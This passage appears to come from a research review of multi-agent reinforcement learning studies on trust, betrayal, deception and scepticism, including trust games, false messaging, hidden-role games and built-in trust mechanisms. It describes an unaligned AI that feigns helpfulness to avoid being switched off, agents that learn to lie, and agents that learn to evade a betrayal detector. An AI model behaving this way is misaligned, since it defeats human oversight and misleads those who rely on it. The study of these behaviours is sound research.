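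The timing depends partly on how the researchers set the exploration and learning rates. To speed up learning, they started both rates high and lowered them gradually. At round 100, agents still acted at random 40 per cent of the time, and exploration reached its final level of 1 per cent only at round 160,000. When both rates were fixed from the start, the agents reached the same outcome but took much longer.

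Few real partners would put up with so many rounds of losses. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) shows how slow learning can reduce earnings for Q-learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After a million rounds, those that never settled on one equilibrium had earned about 17 per cent more than those that reached the best outcome slowly.

Trust failed when Zheng and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.1. A steady income of 1.5 was then worth only 1.67, compared with 3 for a betrayal, so no threat by the trustor could keep the trustee honest. Trust also failed when they set the learning rate α to 0.9, even with γ at 0.9. The trustee then gave future rewards enough weight, but each new experience replaced nine tenths of the old estimate, so the agents could not learn from a longer record. More exploration also steadily reduced trust. Zheng and colleagues compare exploration to a trembling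 hand, because it makes an agent betray or withhold by accident.

### A puzzle in the final policies

The trustor in these final policies is very forgiving. It sends again as soon as the trustee has chosen R, even if the trustee received nothing in that round. The trustee therefore loses only one transfer by betraying, which is too little to deter it, according to the first row of the table above. With γ at 0.9, betraying once and then receiving nothing is worth 3, while honouring trust in both rounds is worth 1.5 + 1.35, or 2.85. A trustee that could work this out would betray in every second round. The difference is only 5 per cent, and the trustee may not detect it while its Q-values shift after every round. Still, the calculation suggests that trust in this experiment was less secure than the high share of TR implies.

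The same calculation offers another explanation for one of Zheng and colleagues' findings. They varied the share that a reciprocating trustee returns and found trust only when this share was below about 0.8, and high trust only up to about 0.5. They concluded that trustworthiness rests on fairness, since the trustee wants to keep at least a fifth of the money, and preferably half. But these agents receive only their own payoff as reward, so they have no reason to care about fairness. If a trustee loses one transfer after a betrayal, it earns more by reciprocating as long as the share it returns is below γ / (1 + γ). For a γ of 0.9, this limit is 0.47, close to the observed 0.5. Even a trustor that never forgave a betrayal could not get such a trustee to return a share above 0.9.

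The trustor also sees more than it would in the ordinary trust game, where a trustee that receives nothing has no decision to make. There, a trustor that withholds its money can't find out whether the trustee has reformed. Here, it sees the trustee's choice even when it sends nothing, so if the trustee chooses R, it can start sending again without having taken a risk. The agents may have needed this to overcome their early distrust. But a choice of R with nothing at stake is not much better than cheap talk. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 review that researchers have paid too little attention to what agents in such models could realistically observe.

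### Which games allow a trustor to trust

Trust also had a lower limit. It emerged only if the multiplier times the returned share was at least 1. For a trustee that always pays, this is the break-even condition that Nobandegani and colleagues derived for scripted trustees. They also proved that their condition holds when the trustee is more generous to a trustor that sends more. Let r be the fraction of its endowment that the trustor sends, K the multiplier, s·rᵐ the share that the trustee returns and p·rⁿ the probability that it returns anything. The trustor's average gain, as a fraction of its endowment, is then

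(K · s · p · rᵐ⁺ⁿ − 1) · r

If K · s · p is above 1, the trustor does best by sending everything.

Under the formula, a cautious trustor can lose money even when full trust is profitable. In one of Nobandegani and colleagues' examples, K is 3, s is 1, p is 0.5, and m and n are both 2. Sending everything then gains half the endowment on average, but sending 90 per cent of it loses a little, and so does every smaller transfer. A trustor that started with small amounts and increased them gradually would lose money at every step and might give up before it discovered that sending everything is profitable.

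Their simulated trustors did discover it. Each chose among 11 fractions by Thompson sampling, which here keeps a separate beta distribution for each fraction. Before each round, the trustor draws a random value from each distribution, calculates what it would earn if these values were the true probabilities, and picks the best fraction. A fraction that has been tried only a few times has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high value and gets another try. The researchers tested constant, linear and quadratic generosity on both sides of the limit, and the trustors' choices matched the analysis in all six cases. This is easier than learning to trust from nothing, because the trustor knew the multiplier and the returned share in advance and only had to estimate the probability.

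### Beyond pairs

Zheng and colleagues also placed 50 agents on a line, each with two neighbours. The share of TR settled at around 0.7, but the agents had to give more weight to future rewards and explore less than in a pair (γ was 0.98 and exploration was 0.1 per cent). Each agent decided separately whether to trust its left and its right neighbour, so the setup was closer to many pairs side by side than to a society in which agents meet strangers.

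Agents that kept changing partners did much worse in *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The study used 240 investors and 120 trustees, all Q-learners in fixed roles, and matched every investor with a random trustee in each of 12,000 rounds. A trustworthy trustee returned half of the multiplied investment, and an untrustworthy one returned nothing. In the main comparisons, untrustworthy trustees earned only 21 per cent more, whereas betrayal doubled the trustee's payoff in Zheng and colleagues' game.

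Despite the smaller temptation, the share of encounters in which an investor met a trustworthy trustee and invested averaged at most 21 per cent for any combination of payoffs. It would have been 25 per cent if all agents had tossed coins. With multipliers from 3.8 to 5.6, the share peaked at 9 to 19 per cent soon after round 3,000 and then fell to between 4 and 13 per cent. When Guo and colleagues extended three of the simulations to 36,000 rounds, trust continued to decline in two of them and recovered late in the third.

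Investors invested more when the multiplier was higher, but not necessarily because they trusted the trustees more. With multipliers near the top of the range, trustees honoured only about 47 per cent of investments. If the chance of being honoured is 50 per cent, investing is worthwhile above a multiplier of 3 for investors that count losses at half their value, 4 for those that weigh gains and losses equally, and 6, the highest multiplier in the study, for those that count losses double. The three types began to invest in that order as the multiplier rose, and the last type hardly invested at all.

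The long gaps between meetings probably explain why trustees did not learn to be reliable. Each investor kept a record of its dealings with each trustee, but it met a particular trustee only once in 120 rounds on average. Even for the more patient trustees, with a γ of 0.95, a reward 120 rounds away counts for only 0.2 per cent of its immediate value. By the reasoning at the start of this section, the threat of permanently losing an investor would deter these trustees only if they expected to meet that investor again within about 34 rounds. The trustees also received a bonus for improving their reputation, but it was at most 0.05, while betraying a single investor brought at least 0.2.

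Reputation could close this gap if it let an investor learn from a trustee's dealings with others. The review by Zheng and colleagues describes a 2025 model by Zhu, Xing and Xia, who placed Q-learners on a grid and added second-order reputation. *Second-Order Reputation Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* explains that such a rule scores an agent on both its own conduct and the reputation of its neighbours. An agent that refuses to help a cheat can then receive a different score from one that refuses to help an honest partner.

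According to the review, Q-learners on the grid settled into a greater variety of stable strategies than agents that copied successful neighbours, though this does not by itself mean more trust. The group could also become wealthier even when the conflict of interest was strong. In a later model by Hu and colleagues, where agents interact in groups as well as in pairs, reputation significantly increased both trust and collective wealth.

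In these models the designer supplies the rule for judging others, so trust does not emerge from the payoffs alone. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025) let agents form reputations from local observations, without a predefined norm, and cooperation in spatial social dilemmas increased. But the reputations affect the agents' rewards, so these agents, too, learn from more than the game's payoffs.

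### Deep learners without a memory

The agents in Gathering, the apple game mentioned earlier, learned only from reward. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two independent agents, each of which used its own neural network instead of a Q-table and treated the other agent as part of its environment. Each agent received a small colour image of its surroundings, made up of 1,008 numbers, and chose among eight actions. An agent could remove its rival by hitting it twice with the beam, but neither agent received a reward for the hits themselves.

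After training for 40 million steps, agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit kept the rival away for longer. These differences appeared early in training, and when further learning changed how often an agent fired, the rate almost always rose. When peaceful agents from rich environments played against aggressive ones from poor environments, their average rewards formed a Prisoner's Dilemma.

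The agents gave future rewards too much weight for impatience to explain their aggression. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a loss 50 steps later still counted for 61 per cent of its value. But the agents chose their actions from the current image alone. When an agent came back after being hit, nothing in its input recorded the attack, so it could not treat an aggressor differently from a peaceful neighbour. Without reprisals that depend on past conduct, a patient agent has no more reason for restraint than an impatient one. Zheng and colleagues' agents, by contrast, received their partner's last move as part of the state.

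Independent deep learners do cooperate in some games. In Leibo and colleagues' other game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey, and both receive a team reward if they are close to it when one of them catches it. They learned to hunt together more often when this reward was larger. Each wolf is rewarded at the catch regardless of what the other did before, so it doesn't need to remember its partner's past behavior. DeepMind also reports that agents with larger networks hunted together more in Wolfpack but attacked each other more in Gathering. Greater learning capacity alone therefore seems unlikely to produce restraint.

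The two lines of research differ in too many ways to show that memory explains their different results. Leibo and colleagues' agents also had to learn how to move, find apples and aim a beam, while Zheng and colleagues' agents only had to choose between two moves. One could test the memory explanation by adding one number to each Gathering agent's input that records whether the other agent fired at it when they last met. If the agents still attacked each other as often, the difficulty of the task would be a more likely cause than the missing record.

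## How do agents learn to mislead, and others to disbelieve them?

The agents in Gathering could harm each other only openly, by firing a beam. An agent that can send messages, or that knows another agent is watching it, can also gain by getting the other to act on something false. Researchers have built agents that do this, and a few have also studied how the misled agents respond. The conclusions from these experiments depend partly on what counts as misleading.

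### What counts as misleading

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines deception without mentioning beliefs or intentions, since it is debatable whether artificial agents have any. Its main example is a game between an AI system and a human. The system is equally likely to be aligned with the human's wishes or unaligned, and only the system knows which. It chooses whether to help people, and the human sees this choice and decides whether to switch the system off. The system gets 1 point for acting according to its type and loses 1 for acting against it. It also gets 10 points if it stays on and loses 10 if the human switches it off. The human gets 1 point for keeping an aligned system on or switching an unaligned one off, and loses 1 otherwise.

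An unaligned system gets −9 (1 − 10) if it openly refuses to help and 9 (−1 + 10) if it helps. In the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues examine, both aligned and unaligned systems therefore help, and the human never switches the system off. The human's average payoff is 0, compared with 1 if the system revealed its type.

Under their definition, the system has an incentive to deceive the human about its type when three conditions hold, and this equilibrium meets all of them. First, the system has an incentive to influence the human, because the human would have switched it off half the time if it had revealed its type against its own interest. Second, the influence works only through what the human can infer about the type, because the system's behaviour would no longer affect the decision if the human could see the type directly. Third, a human who could see the type would act differently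 from one who can't.

The definition is deliberately broad. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, an AI system wants to prevent a nuclear launch and can withhold an intelligence report it has not read. It does so if the report is more likely to be reassuring than alarming, because in that case the human will not launch without seeing it. This counts as deception, although the system has said nothing false. In a third example, a system rewarded for accurate predictions gives the location of a diamond in coordinates too precise for a human to understand. This also counts, although the system gains nothing from the human's confusion.

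Even an honest mistake can meet the definition. If a well-meaning agent reports the readings of an unreliable sensor, all the conditions hold, because its partner would sometimes act differently if it saw the truth. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they based their definition on truthfulness (getting the facts right) rather than honesty (accurately reporting one's own observations). They chose this demanding standard because it gives stronger guarantees in safety-critical uses.

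For competing agents, it is more useful to define deception narrowly, as causing another agent to hold a false belief, or to act as if it did, in order to gain from it. This excludes the faulty sensor and the incomprehensible coordinates, but includes silence if the silent agent gains from the other's wrong conclusion. For a learning agent, "in order to gain" means that training preserved the behaviour because its effect on the other agent brought reward. An experimenter can test this by removing the gain and seeing whether the behaviour still develops.

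An agent can break a promise without deceiving anyone. A Q-learner that has learned to return half of a transfer, and promises to do so, may still keep everything in an occasional round because it explores at random. Its promise was accurate when it was made. A trustee deceives the trustor if it promises half while its policy is to keep everything, and the trustor acts on that promise. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares language-model agents' stated intentions with their next moves and reports a lie rate of 44 per cent even without permission to lie, but this comparison can't separate lies from changes of mind.

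*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* defines lying as saying something one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. An agent can therefore lie without deceiving anyone, if nobody believes the lie, and can deceive without saying anything.

### A selfish agent in a cooperative team

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) provides the clearest demonstration that an agent can learn to deceive. The agents move through a grid world, see only their surroundings and exchange learned vectors with nearby agents. In two tasks, six agents have to cover either a whole map or its right-hand side, and an agent earns a reward for entering a cell that none of them has visited. In the third task, 16 agents each have to reach their own goal without sharing a cell with another agent.

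The researchers first trained a fully cooperative team. They then replaced one member with a selfish agent and trained only that agent, for its own reward, while the others kept their policies. In one version it could send messages and in another it could not. Finally, they let the rest of the team resume training. The table gives the average return per agent, with the team's figure first and the selfish agent's second:

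| Task | Cooperative team | Selfish agent silent | Selfish agent sends messages | After the team adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the whole map | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Cover the right-hand side | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Reach separate goals | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

Compared with staying silent, sending messages raised the selfish agent's return by 128, 229 and 112 per cent in the three tasks and lowered the others' returns by 22, 27 and 68 per cent. In the covering tasks, the messages mostly moved reward from the team to the selfish agent. On the right-hand side of the map, for example, the six agents' total return stayed at 265. In the third task, the selfish agent gained about 20 while each of the other 15 lost about 19, so the total fell from 438 to 171.

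Blumenkamp and Prorok tested whether the messages were false, since a higher return alone doesn't prove it. They trained a decoder to take a cooperative agent's message and reconstruct what that agent had seen. In the first task, the decoder scored 0.82 out of 1 on cooperative agents' messages but only 0.29 on the selfish agent's. They also found that the false messages distorted the other agents' internal estimates of which cells the team had covered. The team already shared a code before the selfish agent arrived, so it makes sense to call that agent's messages false.

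The researchers also tested what happened when the selfish agent had nothing to gain from lying. They physically separated the agents so that they no longer competed for the same cells, and the selfish agent's ability to send messages then made no difference to performance. The agent had learned to lie without being directly rewarded for it, because it gave no weight to the other agents' rewards and false messages helped it when resources were limited.

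The selfish agent had an advantage few real competitors would have, because gradients passed from the other agents' networks into its messages during training. An agent that had to discover useful lies by trial and error might learn them much more slowly, or not at all.

Once the team could adapt, the selfish agent earned less than it had when it was silent. The results suggest that the team did this by ignoring some messages rather than all of them. On the right-hand side of the map, a cooperative team without communication earned 38.9 per agent, or 233 in total. The adapted team and the selfish agent together earned 264, so the team members were probably still using each other's messages. It is less clear how they recognised the false ones, since each agent receives its neighbours' messages combined into one vector. They may have learned what false reports look like rather than which agent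 to distrust.

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained the two sides in turn and left simultaneous training for future work. The adapted team therefore learned to resist one set of lies, and the selfish agent had no chance to learn new ones.

### A partner that cannot stop believing

*A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) pairs the learner with a partner that never adapts. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a small world containing food, but each can see only the other's world, so they have to tell each other where to look. If Alice sends Bob to an empty cell, his food stays uneaten and may turn up in her world in the next round. She can't do this indefinitely, because hunger distorts an agent's messages, and a starving Bob would guide her poorly.

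Pittaras trained Alice for 100,000 steps, while Bob always told the truth. Alice sent more and more false locations and earned more than Bob. Bob could not respond by lying to her or ignoring her, so only the effect of his hunger on his messages restrained Alice. The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that an agent gains by betraying a partner who trusts it unconditionally.

The measure of betrayal is also weak because it counts any message that points to an empty cell, including those an untrained Alice sends at random. The increase in betrayal during training is therefore better evidence than its level. But Pittaras interprets both agents' falling hunger as a sign that both became better at sending true locations, which is hard to reconcile with growing betrayal. The results are preliminary, as Pittaras acknowledges.

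Pittaras also tried to discourage betrayal, first training a classifier to recognise it from 33 features of the agents' behaviour, such as their hunger, rewards and messages, recorded over 500 games. The classifier reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed betrayals and false alarms) of 68 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for a baseline that guessed from probabilities. When Pittaras used its output as a penalty during training, the classifier's betrayal scores fell almost to zero, but apparently because the agents had learned to avoid detection. Pittaras suspects that the features did not capture deceptive behaviour precisely enough.

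An agent can mislead a learner through the rewards it gives, without sending false messages about the world. Chelărescu's *Deception in Social Learning* (2021) reviews algorithms that let agents reward each other directly, which can help them cooperate in social dilemmas. An agent that accepts these rewards has to trust the giver's judgement about what to learn. Chelărescu notes that most of this research uses populations of similar agents, and asks what would happen if one of them were competing with the rest.

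The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section shows how the trick could work. Suppose one player always defects but pays the other 0.6 whenever it cooperates. The other player then gets 0.1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so a Q-learner learns to cooperate. If the payments stop, the learner loses 0.5 each time it cooperates, but it keeps cooperating until its Q-value for cooperating drops below 0. With a discount factor of 0 and no exploration, this takes 2 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1 and 19 rounds at 0.01. Zheng and colleagues found that trust emerged only between slow learners, which are also the learners a partner can exploit longest after changing its behaviour.

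### Rewarding agents for hiding who they are

In these experiments, deception was at most a means to some other reward. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes such cases from deceptive reinforcement learning, in which the designer makes deception part of the objective. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) takes the second approach in a game inspired by Werewolf and Among Us, where players have to cooperate without knowing who is on their side.

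Four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier must find and shoot the general, and one green soldier harvests trees. Soldiers can only move and shoot, so they reveal their roles through their actions. Blue and green soldiers can't see anyone else's role, though they can recognise individuals by colour.

Aitchison and colleagues gave red a bonus for actions that made it look less red, a method they call Bayesian belief manipulation. It compares how likely a red soldier would be to take an action with how likely an average soldier would be to take it, given what the observer currently believes:

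ρ = (probability that a red soldier takes the action) / (average probability over all roles, weighted by the observer's beliefs)

bonus = −log ρ

By Bayes' rule, the observer should multiply its estimate that the soldier is red by ρ. Suppose it thinks a soldier is red with probability 0.2, green with 0.2 and blue with 0.6. If a red soldier would fire east 60 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent, the weighted average is 0.2 and ρ is 0.6/0.2, or 3. Firing east would raise the observer's estimate from 0.2 to 0.6 and give red a bonus of −1.1. Now suppose red would walk to a tree 10 per cent of the time, green 80 per cent and blue 10 per cent. The average is then 0.24 and ρ is 0.42, so walking to a tree would lower the estimate from 0.2 to 0.08 and give red a bonus of 0.88.

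Red can't see what the observer knows, so during training a separate network learns to predict how the other agents would interpret each action. The researchers scaled the bonus to make up about a quarter of red's reward, and compared four training runs with the bonus to four without.

With the bonus, blue soldiers assigned an average probability of 0.62 to the other players' true roles, compared with 0.71 without it. Aitchison and colleagues note that a blue soldier who knew only its own role and the size of each team would score 0.66, so deception seems to have left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing, but this conclusion is shaky because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap and both include 0.66. Red's average score rose from −8.7 to −7.2 on a scale from −10 to 10. Blue took longer to learn to win against deceptive opponents but ended up equally successful.

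Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Either deception was of little use in this game or it was too hard to discover. The green soldier, which had no quarrel with anyone and received no bonus, did learn to conceal its role. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red pretended to be green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green and forced green to disguise itself to survive.

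Later experiments with language models suggest that only agents that have to learn deception from scratch have this difficulty. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents based on language models deceived by default. When given permission to deceive, they did so more often, but it didn't help them win.

### A buyer who hides what it likes

None of the agents described so far expected to be deceived before it happened. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) shows how agents can come to expect deception when they reason about each other's reasoning, an ability known as theory of mind.

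A buyer first walks to one of two fruits, an apple or an orange, and eats it. Its payoff is the value of the fruit minus the distance. A seller watches this choice, knowing the distances but not the values. It works out which fruit the buyer seems to prefer and sets a price for each. The buyer then buys one. The values of the two fruits add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices.

Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. The agents in the study choose somewhat randomly, but this example leaves that out to make the logic easier to follow.

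The simplest buyer, at level −1, ignores the seller. It gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 from the apple and 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 from the orange, so it picks the orange. The level 0 seller assumes it is dealing with such a buyer and infers that anyone who walks 9 steps for an orange must value it at 9 or more, so it charges just under 9. The buyer gains another 0.5 from the purchase, for a total of 1.

A level 1 buyer anticipates this and picks the apple. The seller now infers only that the apple is worth more than 1 to the buyer. If every value from 1 to 10 is equally likely, a price of m for the apple brings in an average of m × (10 − m)/9, which is highest at 5. The orange then also costs 5. The buyer loses 0.5 on the apple but gains 4.5 on the orange, so it ends up with 4 instead of 1, while the seller gets 5 instead of 9. The buyer has told no lie, and unlike cheap talk, its signal required a sacrifice,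 because it had to eat a fruit it didn't like.

A level 2 seller knows that a buyer this close to the apple will pick the apple regardless of preference, so the seller learns nothing from the choice and prices both fruits the same.

| Level | Agent | Assumes it faces | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | Nobody | Picks the orange |
| 0 | Seller | A level −1 buyer | Believes the choice and charges almost 9 for the orange |
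| 1 | Buyer | A level 0 seller | Picks the apple, then buys the orange for 5 |
| 2 | Seller | A level 1 buyer | Ignores the choice and charges 5 for each fruit |
| 3 | Buyer | A level 2 seller | Picks the apple, like the level 1 buyer |

Alon and colleagues measured deception by the mutual information between the buyer's values and its first choice. Without randomness, a level −1 buyer at these distances picks the orange only when it values the apple at less than 1, which happens one time in ten, so its choice carries 0.47 bits. A level 1 buyer always picks the apple, so its choice carries no information. They measured scepticism by how much the seller's beliefs change when it sees the choice, and in this example the level 2 seller's beliefs don't change.

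The sceptical seller still believes signals that a buyer would lose too much by faking. If the buyer picks the apple even though it is the more distant fruit, the seller takes this as strong evidence that the buyer likes apples, because a deceptive buyer would go that far only for an apple it valued highly. At a distance of 7, for instance, a level 1 buyer picks the apple more than half the time only if it values the apple at about 7.5 or more, whereas a simple buyer does so from 7. A level 3 buyer therefore has few new ways to deceive the seller. If it walked to its preferred fruit, the seller would charge even more for that fruit.

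In Alon and colleagues' study, deception and scepticism arose because each agent maximised its reward against an opponent with conflicting interests. The researchers did not reward these behaviours directly, and they stress that theory of mind alone would not have produced them. Each agent came with a model of the level just below it and calculated its best response, rather than learning by trial and error. The calculation grows quickly with each level, and with ten possible opponents, an agent at level 3 has to solve about 1,000 planning problems.

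### Too much suspicion

The level 2 seller does well only if its buyer is at level 1. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when a sceptic misjudges its partner. They used a 12-round ultimatum game in which a sender offers the receiver a share of 1 unit each round. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing in that round.

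A simple sender starts by offering nothing. It raises its offer after a refusal and lowers it after an acceptance, so a receiver that understands this refuses until the offers are good. A more sophisticated sender exploits such receivers by opening with an offer of 0.1 to 0.4, as a random sender might. The receiver concludes that refusing would have no effect and accepts the low offers that follow. A sceptical receiver, one level above this sender, recognises the deception and refuses, which can lead to better offers.

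The sceptic's sophisticated reasoning put it at a disadvantage against a simple sender. The sender's low opening offers didn't fit the sceptic's picture of a deceiver, so the sceptic concluded that they were random and accepted them, which gave the sender no reason to offer more. One refusal would have shown the sceptic that it was wrong, but it never refused. It also needed five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for a less suspicious receiver, because it had to rule out a trick first. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) uses the same game to test a defence for receivers whose opponents out-think them.

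### Three ways for trust to be absent

In all these experiments, some agent ends up not relying on another. It may never have formed any trust, it may have stopped trusting the other agent after a betrayal, or it may withhold trust because it expects to be betrayed. Only the last two cases are mistrust.

| Form | What happened before | Best example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never formed | No useful experience with the partner | Blue soldiers in the hidden-role game | The agent treats reliable and unreliable partners alike |
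| Withdrawn | Reliance, then betrayal | The team that adapted to a selfish member | Reliance falls after false messages, but not after true ones |
| Withheld in anticipation | No betrayal, but a known motive for one | The level 2 seller | Reliance returns when the motive disappears |

The hidden-role game is the least clear-cut of the three. Roles change in every game, so a blue soldier starts without knowing any partner's role, and when red is deceptive, it ends the game knowing about as much as it could infer from the team sizes alone. But blue's policy also reflects millions of earlier encounters with red, which may have taught it some general suspicion. Selfish negotiators whose cheap talk never acquired a meaning are a clearer example.

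The team of agents in Blumenkamp and Prorok's study relied on its members' messages, performed worse when some were false, and recovered once it could learn from the experience. The level 2 seller meets its buyer only once, so it has no earlier losses to learn from. It is sceptical because it takes into account what the buyer could gain by misleading it.

Bob went on trusting because Pittaras had programmed him to, so he belongs in none of these categories. His failure to find food shows how trust can harm an agent that can't withdraw it.

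Mistrust leaves both sides worse off only when relying on each other would have produced something for them to share, as in the trust game. In the fruit example, the price divides a fixed sum between buyer and seller, so the seller's scepticism destroys nothing. The buyer's deception does lower their combined payoff by 1, because the buyer eats a fruit worth 0.5 less than the walk instead of one worth 0.5 more. In the ultimatum game, the misguided sceptic accepts nearly every offer, so the full unit still gets divided and the sender gains what the sceptic loses. If the sceptic had refused offers out of suspicion, both would have lost. Alon and colleagues' 2023 article mentions an earlier study of a repeated game in which this kind of misplaced sophistication led agents to stop trusting each other and lose reward.

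## Does building a trust mechanism into agents help?

The team in Blumenkamp and Prorok's study needed further training before it could resist its selfish member. A designer can instead build trust into agents from the start, for example with a score that rises and falls with experience or a filter on whose messages they use. Most researchers who have tried this report a gain, but several left out the comparison needed to measure it.

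### Emergent Trust Learning

Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, propose Emergent Trust Learning (ETL), an add-on for ordinary reinforcement learners. An agent with ETL keeps a number T, its trust, between −1 and 1. At each step it turns what has just happened into two signals. Support, s, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how favourable the outcome was. Dissatisfaction, d, is 0 or more and measures harm, risk or unfairness. The designer decides what feeds these signals. In a harvesting game, support might be the amount of resource left nearby, and dissatisfaction the damage the agent has received. The agent then revises its trust:

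change in T = a · s − b · d + c · (T̄ − T)

new T = T + change, cut off at −1 and 1

T̄ is a smoothed average of past trust. The weights a, b and c set how strongly the agent responds to good outcomes, to bad outcomes and to its own history.

Suppose T is 0.4, T̄ is 0.6, and the agent has a poor round in which s is 0.2 and d is 0.8. With illustrative weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, T changes by 0.02 − 0.16 + 0.02 = −0.12 and falls to 0.28.

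Trust is cut off at T = 1, so further good rounds cannot raise it, and an agent with a thousand good rounds loses trust about as fast as one with twenty. With the beta score, the agent with the longer record would lose trust more slowly. The floor at −1 limits how far trust has to rise to recover after a run of bad rounds.

Trust also affects how much the agent experiments. If T has varied a lot, the agent multiplies its exploration rate ε by 1.1 at each step, up to 0.9. Otherwise it multiplies ε by 0.995, down to a set minimum. Unstable trust can raise ε from 0.1 to 0.9 in 24 steps, while stable trust takes about 440 steps to bring it back down. The level of trust doesn't affect this adjustment, so ε falls just as far for an agent that others always treat badly as for one they always treat well. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026)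 describes a related rule for Q-learners, in which agents with a poor reputation explore more and can repair their reputation by cooperating.

The agent uses its level of trust, T, when it picks an action. The probability of the action is 1 − ε if T is above 0.5 and the situation looks stable, and ε otherwise. Chen and colleagues explain that agents exploit cooperative actions in the first case and explore in the second. If the formula refers to the cooperative action, as this suggests, an agent with ε at 0.05 cooperates 95 per cent of the time in the first case and 5 per cent in the second.

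### What ETL achieved

In the first test, agents moved around a grid and harvested tiles, which then yielded little or nothing for a while. Each agent's reward was the amount it collected. Over 30 runs, agents with ETL clashed less often than the same learners without it, exhausted fewer tiles and left more resources at the end of each episode. Chen and colleagues also describe the agents' individual returns as competitive, but for the grid they plot only clashes and the state of the map.

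The second test takes place in a four-floor tower with one agent on each floor. A platform with 4 units of food starts at the top and moves down, and each agent may take 0, 1 or 2 units. An agent's reward is the number of units it eats, or −1 if its hunger has reached the maximum. After every round the agents move to random floors.

If everyone takes 2 units, the agents on the top two floors eat everything. Each agent then gets 2 units half the time, which is the same average as when everyone takes 1, so restraint prevents starvation but doesn't bring more food. But one agent that takes 2 while the others take 1 gets 2 units on three of the floors and 1 on the lowest. That averages 1.75 units, 75 per cent more than if it took 1, and the extra food comes from the share of whoever is at the bottom.

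Ordinary Q-learners and Monte Carlo control, another standard learner, never reached stable cooperation in the tower. With ETL the success rate stayed above 90 per cent. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the ordinary learners, which chose at random 10 per cent of the time. With four of them, at least one would act at random in about a third of all rounds, however well they had learned. The success rate with ETL was also high and flat throughout training, which Chen and colleagues take as a possible sign of fast convergence from a favourable start. But the agents may have cooperated because of how the researchers had set the mechanism, and had little left to learn.

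The recovery test is better evidence of learning. Chen and colleagues forced all four agents to take 2 units for the first 200 episodes, and the success rate stayed near zero. Once the agents could choose for themselves, it climbed back above 90 per cent after about 3,000 episodes. Recovery took much longer than the 200 forced episodes, but it shows that agents can leave a bad state without being rewarded for cooperating. However, all four agents followed the same algorithm, so none was trying to exploit the others' recovery.

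In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with ETL played 500 rounds against each of several fixed strategies. These included always cooperating, always defecting, moving at random, and Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Two others changed their behaviour after an opening phase, to test whether an opponent could win the agent's trust and then abuse it. ETL had the highest success rate of all the strategies. Against the opponents that defected, it lost some early rounds and then cooperated less.

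A game counted as a success if the strategy averaged more than 2.5 points a round. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, but exploiting a cooperator earns 5 and also counts. Against a random player, Tit-for-Tat averages about 2.25 and fails, while a player that always defects averages 3 and passes. An agent with ETL would have to defect in more than two thirds of the rounds to pass against the same opponent. Its first place therefore shows that it scored well, but not how much of its score came from cooperation.

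### Trust in whom?

ETL's number is hard to call trust in the sense of relying on a trustee, because it describes a particular partner in only one of the three tests, the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent has a single opponent per game. An agent in the tower responds to how much food reaches it. If the platform started with 2 units instead of 4, trust would fall on the lower floors even though no agent had behaved worse. An agent on the top floor always finds the platform full, however the others behave. When one greedy agent leaves nothing for the bottom floor, the agent there loses trust in its situation as a whole, and in the next round it may take food from neighbours who did nothing wrong.

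Chen and colleagues left out identities deliberately. They argue that trust mechanisms usually assume lasting identities and repeated meetings, which are missing in many settings, such as anonymous online platforms or game lobbies where strangers play once. This is a fair reason, because an agent that can't recognise anyone has no better guide than its overall experience of dealing with others. But such an agent, like the agents in Gathering, gives no one a personal reason to be reliable.

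The word "emergent" is also too strong if it refers to the trust. The designers defined the trust variable, its update rule and the threshold of 0.5, and chose the signals separately for each environment. The cooperation may be emergent, since no agent received a reward for it.

*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a trust variable that agents work out for themselves. In its system, COOPER, each agent holds a number between −1 and 1 for every other agent. The numbers start at 0 and have no preset meaning. One network updates them using neighbours' opinions, and another uses the agent's last two interactions with the partner. Both networks learn from reward along with the agent's policy, although the researchers added a term that pulls an agent's opinions towards its neighbours' average.

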